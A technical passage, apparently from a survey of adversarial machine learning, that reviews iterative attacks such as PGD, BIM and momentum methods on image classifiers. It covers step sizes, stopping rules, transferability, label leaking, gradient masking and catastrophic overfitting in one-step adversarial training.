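A pixel can move no farther than the step size times the number of steps. If that product is below ε, an attack that starts at the image cannot reach the edge of the ball, so it tests a smaller budget. Kurakin and colleagues used α = 1 on the 0 to 255 scale and min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which gives 10 steps at ε = 8, 20 at ε = 16 and 36 at ε = 32. They judged this to be enough steps to reach the edge while keeping the computation manageable. At ε = 8, it leaves only two steps for corrections after a pixel has reached the edge.

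Current attacks usually take more steps, and larger ones relative to the budget. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) uses a typical setting, 20 steps of 0.25ε, on small images of clothing. Four steps reach the edge of the ball from its centre and eight cross it, which leaves at least twelve for refinement.

| Attack | Budget ε | Step size | Steps | Farthest a pixel can travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
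| Kurakin and colleagues, ImageNet | 16/255 | ε/16 | 20 | 1.25ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 | ε/30 | 40 | 1.33ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 training | 8/255 | ε/4 | 7 | 1.75ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 testing | 8/255 | ε/4 | 20 | 5ε |
| Durgule, Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 and 0.2 | ε/4 | 20 | 5ε |
| Doldo and colleagues, ImageNet | 4/255 | ε/4 | up to 1,000 | 250ε |

With a random start, the seven-step attack can move a pixel by only 14 levels in a ball that is 16 levels wide, so about one pixel in eight starts too far from a given edge to reach it. This matters little during training, because the same image will be used again with a different starting point, but it matters more when testing the finished model.

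A larger step crosses the ball with fewer gradient computations, but the attack then oscillates more widely around a peak in the loss instead of settling close to it. Because the right step size depends on the budget, *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) tunes it separately for each ε, using 40 steps and five restarts, and notes that a smaller budget usually needs a smaller step. With a step of 0.05 in a ball of radius 0.02, each move would push every pixel to the edge of the ball, much like repeated FGSM.

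Setting α to a fixed fraction of ε removes that problem, but the steps then grow with the budget while the curvature of the loss stays the same, so they can overshoot a peak. In the one-pixel example, steps of 0.25ε reach the peak when ε = 0.2. When ε = 0.6, the steps are 0.15 long, the attack alternates between 0 and 0.15, and its best gain is 0.0375 instead of 0.05. The attack does worse with three times the budget, even though the larger ball contains the smaller one. Some later versions of PGD avoid this by shortening the step when progress stalls.

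An attacker can use extra computation to make each run longer or to do more runs. Mądry and colleagues tried both on an adversarially trained MNIST network with ε = 0.3. The table shows the network's accuracy under each attack.

| | 1 run | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps per run | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 steps per run | 91.8% | 89.3% |

Going from 40 steps to 100 took 60 more gradients per image and lowered the accuracy by 1.4 points. Going from one run to 20 lowered it by 2.8 points but took 760 more gradients, so lengthening the run was the better first use of computation on this network. Restarts still found errors that the longer run had missed, even though different starts usually reached very similar final losses in the same researchers' experiments. A small difference in loss can change the predicted label of an image near the decision boundary.

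### When to stop and which point to keep

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of steps, but on easy images most of those steps are unnecessary. Doldo and colleagues attacked an undefended ImageNet network with ε = 4/255 and steps of ε/4, and the median image was misclassified after only three steps. On twelve adversarially robust models, the median was two or three steps among the images that the attack flipped. The PGD implementations in three popular libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans and ART) did not check for success during the attack, so they would have run every image for the full number of steps.

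Most of the computation in testing a robust model is spent on images whose predicted class never changes. On these images, a PGD run with a fixed step often falls into a cycle. Suppose an image has two pixels, ε = 0.2, and the loss is highest at δ = (0.3, 0.03), outside the ball, and falls with distance from that point. Starting from the original image, steps of 0.05 in each pixel take δ to (0.05, 0.05), (0.1, 0), (0.15, 0.05) and (0.2, 0). The first pixel is now at the edge of the ball, so each further step pushes it outwards and the projection puts it back. The second pixel keeps overshooting 0.03, so the attack alternates between (0.2, 0.05) and (0.2, 0) for as long as it runs.

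Once a run returns to an earlier point, it must repeat the same path, because the next step depends only on the current point. Doldo and colleagues store a short numerical fingerprint of each perturbation and stop when one recurs. On the twelve robust models, with a limit of 1,000 steps, this gave exactly the same robust accuracy as the full runs. It saved up to 96% of the steps on some models, but under 2% on two CIFAR-100 models, where most of the unflipped images had not begun to cycle by the limit. All the cycles they saw lay on the boundary of the ball, unlike the one in the one-pixel example. The method does not apply to attacks with momentum, where the next step also depends on earlier gradients.

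Once a run enters a cycle, continuing it will find nothing new, but a run from another starting point might still succeed. Doldo and colleagues also tested a version that jumps to a new random point after each cycle, and it lowered the measured accuracy by at most 0.34 points on seven CIFAR models.

If a run reaches its step limit without a cycle, the loss may still be rising. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) check for this in *Indicators of Attack Failure* by tracking the best loss so far at every step. They flag the run as incomplete if the last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement. They cite two published defences whose evaluations used only 7 and 10 steps of PGD. No single limit suits every image. Liang and colleagues ran a self-adjusting version of PGD for up to 500 steps on 88 CIFAR-10 images and up to 1,000 steps on 85 ImageNet images. The step with the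 highest loss differed widely from image to image, and for many it came after the attack's default limit.

The attacker must also decide which point to return. An oscillating run can reach a misclassified point and then move back, so the last point may be classified correctly even though an earlier one fooled the model. Pintor and colleagues call this a silent success. They found that the PGD implementations in the three libraries above and in a fourth, Torchattacks, returned the last point even when an earlier one had succeeded. Keeping the best point found so far takes almost no extra computation, since the forward pass at each step already gives the label and the loss. Any misclassified point along the path is enough for measuring robust accuracy, while the point with the highest loss is usually more useful for adversarial training.

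### What a run looks like

Mądry and colleagues plotted the loss against the iteration number for 20 attack runs started at random points around the same image. The loss climbed steadily and levelled off after a small number of steps, and the runs stayed fairly close together, especially on CIFAR-10. The plateau was far lower on adversarially trained networks than on normally trained ones.

The path of an attack, as well as its result, may therefore indicate how robust a model is. Durgule tested this idea on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 grey images of clothing in ten classes, using a small network with two convolutional layers. He trained one version of the network normally and two adversarially, with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. For each version, he recorded one 20-step run on 3,000 images that the model had classified correctly. He measured the loss at every step, the step at which the label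 first became wrong, and the gradient alignment, which is the cosine of the angle between successive gradients (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle).

The normally trained network's loss rose sharply, and most of its images failed at the first step. The two robust networks had similar loss curves, with average final losses of 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies at a budget of 0.2 were 8.4% and 68.2%. Durgule concludes that models with very different robustness can have similar loss and alignment paths, but that their failure times differ.

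The evidence for this is weaker than those two accuracies suggest. The published paths come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, where the robust networks had nearly equal accuracies of 73.0% and 75.3%, so one would expect similar loss curves. The alignment paths were not very similar either. At the first step, the average alignment was 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2. The less aligned network held up better at the larger budget, which still supports the narrower point that steady gradients are not a sign of robustness.

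Failure times have a built-in advantage, because the share of images that never fail is the accuracy under that run. But they could not have separated the two robust networks by much at a budget of 0.1, where about 85% of the correctly classified images survived on one and 89% on the other (robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy). The clear separation is between the normally trained network and the two robust ones. Plotting failure times is still useful for spotting runs that were too short, since their images are still failing in the last few steps.

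## How much more damage do iterative attacks do, and at what cost?

How much more damage iterative attacks do depends mostly on the model. On an ordinary ImageNet network with a budget of 8/255, accuracy was about 38% under FGSM and below 2% under the most effective iterative attack. On adversarially trained networks, iteration lowers accuracy by a further 4 to 11 points in the tests described below, and most of that drop comes from the first few extra gradients. If the attacker has to compute the perturbation on one network and use it on another, extra steps can even weaken the attack.

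### An undefended network at budgets from 2 to 128

In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin and colleagues attacked an undefended Inception v3 network on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with budgets ε from 2 to 128 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. At the smallest budgets, FGSM halved top-1 accuracy and cut top-5 accuracy by about 40%. Top-5 accuracy only requires the correct class to be among the five highest scores. As ε increased, both accuracies stayed roughly level up to 32, then fell slowly to almost zero at 128.

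The flat stretch results from FGSM's fixed step length. When the budget grows from 2 to 32, a perturbation sixteen times longer in the same direction replaces the short one, even where the short one worked. This moves some images across a decision boundary and others past the region where the model was wrong. Beyond 32, the perturbation starts to obscure the picture, and Kurakin and colleagues note that even people can no longer recognise the result. At 128, the attacker hardly needs a gradient because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, anyone who may change each pixel by more than half its range can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

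The basic iterative method did more damage than FGSM at budgets below 48 but stopped improving after that. It recomputes the gradient at each step, so its perturbations are finer and leave the picture recognisable even at large budgets. This is an advantage at small budgets, but FGSM catches up at large ones because it destroys the image's content.

The most effective attack was the iterative method that targets the least likely class. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* gives exact top-1 accuracies for undefended Inception v3 networks at the smaller budgets. These networks correctly classified 76.8% to 78.4% of unaltered images.

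| Attack | Gradients at ε = 8 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 1 | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Basic iterative method | 10 | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Iterated towards the least likely class | 10 | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

At budgets of 2 and 4, a single step towards the least likely class did slightly more damage than several steps of the basic iterative method, so the choice of loss mattered at least as much as the number of steps. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) offer a reason in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*. The gradient of the cross-entropy raises the scores of all the wrong classes at once, in proportion to their probabilities, so the attack may not concentrate on any of them, whereas a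 targeted loss concentrates on one. But a single targeted step overshoots, as FGSM does, and accuracy rose from 27.2% to 29.5% when the budget doubled from 8 to 16.

The basic iterative method's plateau at about 26% is still unexplained. Adversarial inputs existed for nearly all of those images, since the targeted attack found them. At ε = 16, top-5 accuracy was 28.8%, only three points above top-1, so when the attack worked, it usually pushed the correct class out of the top five. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) later reported that only ten plain iterative steps with the same budget fooled an Inception v3 on 100% of 1,000 images. The plateau was probably due to some detail of the 2016 set-up rather than a limit of untargeted iteration.

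### Adversarially trained networks

The gap is much smaller on networks trained to resist attack. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was 87.3% accurate on clean images. At ε = 8/255, its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares several attacks at the same budget. Its baseline is a ResNet-18, a fairly small network by current standards, with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The baseline's accuracy was 85.0% on clean images, 57.0% under FGSM, 49.1% under 20-step PGD, 47.5% under 100-step PGD and 44.3% under AutoAttack, the fixed sequence of four attacks that serves as the standard test.

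Twenty-step PGD needs twenty times as much computation as FGSM because each step requires one gradient. Xie and colleagues count 4,900 steps for AutoAttack. The table shows each drop in accuracy divided by the number of extra steps.

| Network | Change of attack | Extra steps | Fall in accuracy (points) | Points per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | none to FGSM | 1 | 31.2 | 31.2 |
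| | FGSM to 7-step PGD | 6 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| | 7-step to 20-step PGD | 13 | 4.2 | 0.32 |
| Gonçalves and colleagues | none to FGSM | 1 | 28.1 | 28.1 |
| | FGSM to 20-step PGD | 19 | 7.8 | 0.41 |
| | 20-step to 100-step PGD | 80 | 1.6 | 0.02 |
| | 100-step PGD to AutoAttack | up to 4,800 | 3.2 | 0.0007 |

The first gradient accounted for about three quarters of the total damage on Mądry and colleagues' network and more than two thirds on the ResNet-18. On the undefended Inception v3 at the same budget, FGSM did only about half as much damage as the best iterative attack. This fits the earlier finding that robust networks are closer to linear.

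Other data also show that additional steps soon do little further damage. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the accuracy of Gonçalves and colleagues' ResNet-18 fell from 23.8% under FGSM to 20.3% under a 20-step attack and 19.9% under a 100-step attack. The accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) fell from 65.9% under FGSM to 56.4% under ten steps of PGD. Ten more steps lowered it by 0.8 points, and another thirty by 0.4.

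The gap also differs between defences, which can change their ranking. Gonçalves and colleagues tested a module called CAS, which suppresses some of a network's internal channels. Adding it to the ResNet-18 raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 49.1% to 50.0% but lowered it under AutoAttack from 44.3% to 43.4%. Their own module raised accuracy by 9.5 points under 20-step PGD but by only 3.0 under AutoAttack.

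### What a thousand steps buy

Extending an attack past 100 steps does almost no further damage on most models. Doldo and colleagues used 1,000 steps of PGD and Xie and colleagues used 100, and six robust models appear in both sets of results. Robust accuracy was at most about 0.3 points lower under the longer attack, and on one CIFAR-100 network it was 48.19% under both. The two teams' settings may have differed in other ways, but any benefit from the extra 900 steps was tiny.

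Images that the attack never flips take up almost all of this computation. For ConvNeXt-L, one of Doldo and colleagues' ImageNet models, their published averages imply that the flipped images used about 35,000 of the 29.1 million gradients, or 0.1%.

Changing the loss is a better use of computation. Xie and colleagues maximise the highest wrong-class probability minus the correct-class probability. With 100 PGD steps each, this loss reduced accuracy by at least 1.2 points more than cross-entropy did on all 29 robust models they tested. Their full attack, which uses only one of the two probabilities in the early steps, came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on every model in about 3% of the running time.

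Researchers disagree about how far plain PGD falls short of AutoAttack. Doldo and colleagues report that all but one of their ImageNet results are within one accuracy point of the published AutoAttack scores. Xie and colleagues ran both attacks themselves and found gaps of 2.0 to 3.6 points on ten ImageNet models and 9.2 on an eleventh. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports gaps of 2.3 to 6.0 points for eleven of the models in its table, with both attacks run on 1,000 ImageNet images. Doldo and colleagues probably found smaller gaps because the published scores cover only a subset of the validation images. For the ConvNeXt-L, Xie and colleagues measured 56.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, 1.7 points below what Doldo and colleagues measured with 1,000 steps of PGD.

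### Attacking a different network

All of these results are for attacks that compute gradients on the target model itself. In a transfer attack, which uses gradients from a different model, single-step methods can do more damage than iterative ones.

Kurakin and colleagues tested transfer between four undefended networks (two copies of Inception v3 trained from different random starts, a variant with different units, and Inception v4) with ε = 16. Among altered images that had turned a correct answer from the source network into a wrong one, 47% to 59% of the FGSM images also fooled the target, compared with 30% to 46% for the basic iterative method. The rate was only 9% to 15% for iteration towards the least likely class, although that attack almost never failed on its source.

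Without this filter, much of the difference disappears. The table gives the results from one copy of Inception v3 to the other.

| | FGSM | Basic iterative | Iterated towards least likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on the source, all images | 65% | 78% | 100% |
| Transfer rate, filtered images | 56% | 46% | 13% |
| Error on the target, all images | 52% | 51% | 32% |
| Top-5 error on the target, all images | 28% | 17% | 12% |

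The two measures rank the attacks differently because they are calculated over different numbers of images. Inception v3 misclassifies about 22% of ImageNet images without any attack. Assuming those images stay wrong, FGSM newly fooled the source network on about 43 images in every 100, and 56% of those, or about 24, fooled both networks. The basic iterative method newly fooled the source on about 56, and 46% of those, or about 26, fooled both. Its rate was therefore lower, even though it produced slightly more images that fooled both networks. The filter probably also favours FGSM by leaving it with the easier images, which a single step could flip.

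A different weakness of the unfiltered error is that it includes the target's ordinary mistakes. Subtracting those 22 points leaves about 30 for FGSM, 29 for the basic iterative method and 10 for the targeted one. The filtered rate is more relevant to an attacker who can test images on the source and send only the promising ones, and the unfiltered error to one who has to alter every image. FGSM and the basic iterative method are level in unfiltered top-1 error, but FGSM caused far more top-5 errors on the target, even without the filter.

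Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks overfit to the source model's parameters, much as a model can overfit to its training data. They did not test this idea.

Iterative attacks do not always transfer worse than single-step ones. Mądry and colleagues attacked their robust CIFAR-10 network with perturbations computed on a separately trained robust copy, and accuracy was 67.0% under FGSM and 64.2% under seven-step PGD. With a normally trained copy as the source, accuracy was 85.6% under FGSM and 86.0% under PGD, close to the clean accuracy of 87.3%. Accuracy depended much more on the source network (a difference of about 20 points) than on the attack (less than 3).

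### Adding momentum

In 2017, Dong and colleagues found a small change that makes iterative perturbations transfer much better. Instead of following only the current gradient, their momentum iterative method keeps a running total m of past gradients, starting from zero, and steps according to its sign:

mᵗ⁺¹ = μ·mᵗ + gᵗ/‖gᵗ‖₁

xᵗ⁺¹ = xᵗ + α·sign(mᵗ⁺¹).

Here gᵗ is the gradient at step t, and the decay factor μ controls how much weight older gradients keep. Dividing by the ℓ1 norm stops a step with an unusually large gradient from dominating the total. With μ = 0, the method is ordinary iterative FGSM, and with μ = 1 it adds up all the gradients so far with equal weight. The method requires storing one extra array and doing one extra addition per step.

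Suppose an image has two pixels, and the rescaled gradients at the first two steps are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.7, −0.3). The plain attack raises both pixels, then returns the second to its starting value. With μ = 1, the running total of the gradients after two steps is (1.2, 0.2), so the second pixel keeps rising. It will reverse direction only if later gradients keep pointing the other way.

Dong and colleagues compared the attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images that all their networks classified correctly, so mistakes on unperturbed images don't inflate the success rates. They used ε = 16, ten steps for the iterative attacks and μ = 1. The table gives success rates for perturbations computed on Inception v3.

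| Attack | Inception v3 (source) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| Plain iterative | 100% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| Momentum iterative | 100% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

Adding momentum to the plain iterative attack did not reduce its success on the source network and at least doubled its success on the other three networks. With each of four normally trained networks as the source in turn, FGSM transferred better than the plain iterative attack in ten of the twelve pairings, and the momentum attack transferred better than both in all twelve. As the number of steps rose from one to ten, the plain attack's transfer success fell gradually, while the momentum attack's stayed high. Transfer was best with μ at about 1.

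Dong and colleagues explain the gain from momentum by the shape of the loss. Two networks trained on the same data have similar decision boundaries, but each has small regions of high loss that the other lacks. A plain iterative attack can get stuck in one of these regions, whereas momentum tends to carry it past. As evidence, they show that successive updates point in more similar directions with momentum.

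They also mention a simpler explanation, which deserves more attention. Their step size is ε divided by the number of steps, so a pixel uses its whole budget only if it moves in the same direction at every step. With ten steps of 1.6, a pixel that goes up seven times and down three ends 6.4 levels from where it began, while FGSM moves it by the full 16. All three attacks have the same ℓ∞ budget, but the plain iterative attack's perturbation has a smaller ℓ2 norm than FGSM's, and adding momentum narrows the gap. Part of FGSM's advantage in transfer may therefore come from using more of its budget and have little to do with overfitting.

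Using several source networks also helps. When Dong and colleagues averaged the logits of three networks and attacked the combination, they fooled a fourth, Inception v3, on 45.7% of images with FGSM, 72.1% with plain iteration and 87.9% with momentum. In these ensemble attacks, plain iteration beat FGSM whichever of the four networks they held out. This supports the overfitting account, since a region of high loss that three networks share is more likely to exist in a fourth. An ensemble attack with momentum won both the targeted and untargeted attack competitions at the NIPS conference that year.

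### Iteration and transfer since 2025

Recent results suggest that iteration does not always harm transfer. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) compares attacks on medical imaging models. With access to the target's gradients, FGSM succeeded on 91.5% of images and the iterative attacks on at least 97.7%. When transferred from a single source model, all the attacks, including FGSM, had success rates between 80.5% and 81.4%, while an attack that used several source models at once reached 92.3%. The number of steps made no practical difference to transfer on these models, which were easy to fool.

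Momentum remains useful, but mainly in combination with other techniques. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) tests an existing ensemble attack, CWA, with different update rules. With plain iteration, it fooled convolutional networks 21.3% of the time on average and vision transformers 30.5%. With momentum, the averages were 44.3% and 40.3%. Combining momentum with random changes to the image before each gradient computation raised them to 70.3% and 61.4%. On the transformers, the random changes added more than momentum had.

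The momentum method alone is now a weak baseline. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* (2025), perturbations computed with it on Inception v3 fooled seven other networks 37% of the time on average, compared with about 60% for the best newer attack. Some of the newer attacks average the gradients at several nearby points before each step, so they need more gradient computations for the same number of steps.

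The strength of a transfer attack also depends on the source network. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarially trained sources produce stronger transfer attacks than normally trained ones, as Mądry and colleagues also found on CIFAR-10. But making a robust source more robust may not help. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) examines 68 defended CIFAR-10 models and finds no consistent relation between a source's robustness and how well its perturbations transfer. The correlations fall between −0.5 and 0.5, depending on the attack.

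Targeted transfer attacks need far more steps than the ten that Dong and colleagues used. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) attacks six commercial AI models that accept both images and text. Average success rose from 69.5% with 100 steps to 85.5% with 300, and all six models became easier to fool. Average success was 82.5% with 400 steps and 84.5% with 500. With 100 image pairs per model, the 300-step and 500-step results differ by six successes out of 600, too few to show that the longer attack was worse. The last 200 steps, two fifths of the computation in the 500-step attack, produced no measurable improvement.

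## Why do some models resist one-step attacks but fail against iterative ones?

A network trained on one-step attacks can keep almost all of its accuracy under a one-step attack and lose almost all of it under an iterative one. Iterative attacks lowered accuracy by 4 to 11 points more than FGSM did on networks trained against PGD, but they lower it by about 70 points more on the network described next. Adversarial inputs still exist all around that network's images, but the one-step attack misses them because training has changed the gradient the attack relies on.

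### The 2016 ImageNet experiment

Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network on batches of 32 ImageNet images, replacing 16 in each batch with versions attacked by a single step towards the least likely class. They drew a new budget for every image, up to 16 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, because a network trained at one fixed budget became robust only at that budget. The table gives top-1 accuracy for this network and for an ordinary one.

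| Attack | Training | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | ordinary | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| | one-step adversarial | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterated towards the least likely class | ordinary | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| | one-step adversarial | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Basic iterative method | ordinary | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
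| | one-step adversarial | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by less than one point and brought one-step accuracy almost up to the clean level. Against the targeted iterative attack, it raised accuracy by 5.8 points at the smallest budget and by about one point at the larger ones. Against the basic iterative method, the adversarially trained network was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one at every budget.

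Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative attacks, but this took a lot of computation and brought no benefit. They suspected that a much larger network might be necessary. They were somewhat reassured that iterative perturbations transfer poorly, because an attacker without access to the network would have to use one-step attacks, which the network seemed to resist.

### Label leaking

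When the same researchers trained and tested a network with FGSM, the attack made the network more accurate. The network correctly classified 76.6% of clean images, 86.2% of attacked images at ε = 2 and 88.7% at ε = 8. The attack at ε = 8 therefore corrected at least half of the 23.4% of images that the network had misclassified when clean.

Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the loss gradient, then turns that gradient into a perturbation in a simple, predictable way. They believe the network learns to recognise the perturbation and recover the label from it. The effect disappeared with iterative attacks, whose perturbations are more varied, and with one-step attacks that do not use the true label. A network trained and tested with one-step attacks towards the least likely class scored 77.3% on clean images and between 72.0% and 73.4% on attacked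 ones. Label leaking is easy to overlook on MNIST, where an adversarially trained classifier from 2014 leaked only 79 labels in 10,000 test images.

One of their side experiments supports this explanation. They trained a network on FGSM perturbations computed from its *predicted* labels, which are the same as those computed from true labels for every image it classifies correctly. This change removed nearly all the apparent robustness. Under ordinary FGSM at ε = 8, the network scored 40.9%, compared with 85.3% for one trained with true labels and 37.9% for one with no adversarial training.

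Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, give a different explanation. They trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 using only steps towards the least likely class, so the training perturbations never depended on the true label. FGSM at ε = 16 still raised its accuracy from 92.3% to 95.2%. On smaller networks, they measured the correlation between the gradients at a clean image and at its attacked version. After adversarial training, this correlation fell quickly as the budget grew and became slightly negative at budgets between about 1 and 3. A negative correlation suggests that the loss falls as the image moves further along its original gradient, so a larger step can make the image easier to classify.

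This explanation does not require the network to decode anything, but the evidence for it is weak. The correlations are averages over 128 images, the negative values are small, and Na and colleagues offer them only as a possible cause. On ImageNet, a network trained on least-likely-class steps scored 76.2% under FGSM at ε = 8 and 76.3% on clean images, so any reversal there did not raise accuracy above the clean level. Reversed gradients may explain a gain of a few points, but the 12-point gain seems to also require true labels during training.

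### How training bends the loss

Adversarial training adjusts a model's parameters to lower the loss on attacked images, but it computes the attacks from those same parameters. It can therefore succeed either by making the loss low throughout the ball or by making the gradient at the original image a poor guide to where the loss is high. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, call the second outcome a degenerate minimum. The general term for gradients misleading an attack in this way is gradient masking.

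A small kink in the loss around the original input can make FGSM step in the wrong direction. Suppose an image has one pixel and the budget is 0.2. Within 0.01 of the pixel's original value, the loss rises by 1 per unit moved to the right. Beyond that, it falls by 0.5 per unit moved further right and rises by 5 per unit moved further left. FGSM uses only the slope at the original value, so it moves right by 0.2 and lowers the loss by 0.085. The highest loss is at the left edge of the allowed range, 0.94 above the starting loss.

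Tramèr and colleagues found this kind of curvature in the adversarially trained ImageNet network from 2016. A single step reached about 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The average cosine between the one-step and iterative perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The gradient's average length rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so it had not simply become too small to follow.

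A simple change to the attack confirmed the diagnosis. The attacker uses half the budget on a random step, which moves the image away from the kink, then computes one gradient there and uses the other half to follow it. With a total budget of 16/256, this raised the network's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two half-budget steps that both followed the gradient gave 58.3%, so a random first step worked better on this network. On an ordinary Inception v3, two gradient steps worked better, giving an error rate of 86.3%, compared with 80.0% when the first step was random.

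The adversarially trained network also did not resist transfer attacks as hoped. One-step perturbations computed on an undefended Inception v4 gave it an error rate of 36.3%, almost ten points higher than those computed from its own gradients. Perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network were also weaker than usual against undefended networks, so besides teaching the network to recognise a particular attack, training had weakened the perturbations its gradients produced.

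Ensemble adversarial training is meant to prevent this by computing some of the training perturbations on other, fixed networks, whose gradients the training cannot alter. For Inception v3, the worst error rate under a set of transfer attacks fell from 40.8% to about 34%, and for a larger network from 34.5% to 27.0%. The larger network won the first round of a 2017 defence competition against 69 other entries. Iterative attacks with full access to these networks still succeeded about as often as before.

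Na and colleagues used a similar approach, cascade training, which adds iterative perturbations computed on an already adversarially trained network. Cascade training and a penalty on differences between the network's internal features for clean and attacked images together raised accuracy under the basic iterative method at ε = 4 from 9.2% to 42.5%. Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack failed on only 15 of 100 test images at that budget.

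### Masking by design

The ImageNet network acquired its misleading gradients through training, but a defence can also have unusable gradients because of how its designers built it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call this case obfuscated gradients. These defences can defeat iterative attacks as well, because taking more steps does not help if every gradient is wrong. The paper describes three causes and an attack for each:

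- **Shattered gradients.** The defence contains an operation with no useful derivative, such as a filter that cleans the image before classification. The attacker runs the filter normally on the forward pass but replaces it with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. If the filter's output is close to its input, the attacker can simply treat it as if it changed nothing.
- **Stochastic gradients.** The defence alters the image or the network at random, so one gradient reflects only one random draw. The attacker averages the gradients over many draws.
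- **Exploding or vanishing gradients.** The defence runs a long computation on the image first, such as an optimisation loop, and the gradient through the loop becomes enormous or almost zero. The attacker rewrites the image as a function of other variables, chosen so that the loop leaves the image unchanged, and computes gradients with respect to those variables.

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from ICLR 2018 that had been presented as resistant to attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The team's new attacks reduced accuracy to 0% for four of these, to 5% and 9% for two more, and to 55% for the last, a defence for MNIST. The other two defences used forms of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network kept 47% accuracy at a budget of 0.031, and cascade training kept 15% at 0.015.

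PGD training therefore seemed the reliable option, but it multiplies the computation in each training pass by roughly the number of attack steps, so researchers had a strong reason to return to one-step training and find out when it fails.

### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training often works for a while. In Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), *Fast is better than free*, the name for its sudden failure is catastrophic overfitting. The best timeline comes from Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, who trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255 and saved the network many times per epoch (one full pass through the training images, here about 380 batches). Together with the measurements in Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, it shows the following sequence:

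1. For about the first twenty epochs, FGSM is a good substitute for PGD. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, the average PGD loss never exceeded the FGSM loss by more than 5%.
2. The directions of the two attacks then separate. In Pan's runs, the cosine between them fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, while PGD accuracy held up.
3. Robustness collapses within about 75 batches. Between two saved networks 100 batches apart, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy *rose* from 73% to 80%.
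4. FGSM accuracy jumps. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, it went from 43.5% to 86.7% as PGD accuracy went from 40.1% to zero.
5. Training continues on perturbations that no longer challenge the network, so it is in effect training on clean images, and robustness does not return.

Someone who watched only the one-step accuracy would think that training had suddenly improved. A weak iterative attack can be just as misleading. Pan measured accuracy rising to 86% during the collapse under an attack of three PGD steps of 2/255. Three steps of that size, starting from the original image, cannot reach the edge of the ball.

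### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues found that one-step training could succeed if each perturbation began at a random point in the ball. Their results below are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, tested against PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts.

| Training attack | Step size | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12.4 |
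| The same, stopped before the collapse | 8/255 | 71.1% | 38.9% | 7.9 |
| FGSM from a random point | 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random point | 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random point | 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12.1 |
| Seven-step PGD | – | 82.5% | 50.7% | 68.8 |

They suggested that random starts work by making the training perturbations more varied, with some inside the ball instead of all at its corners.

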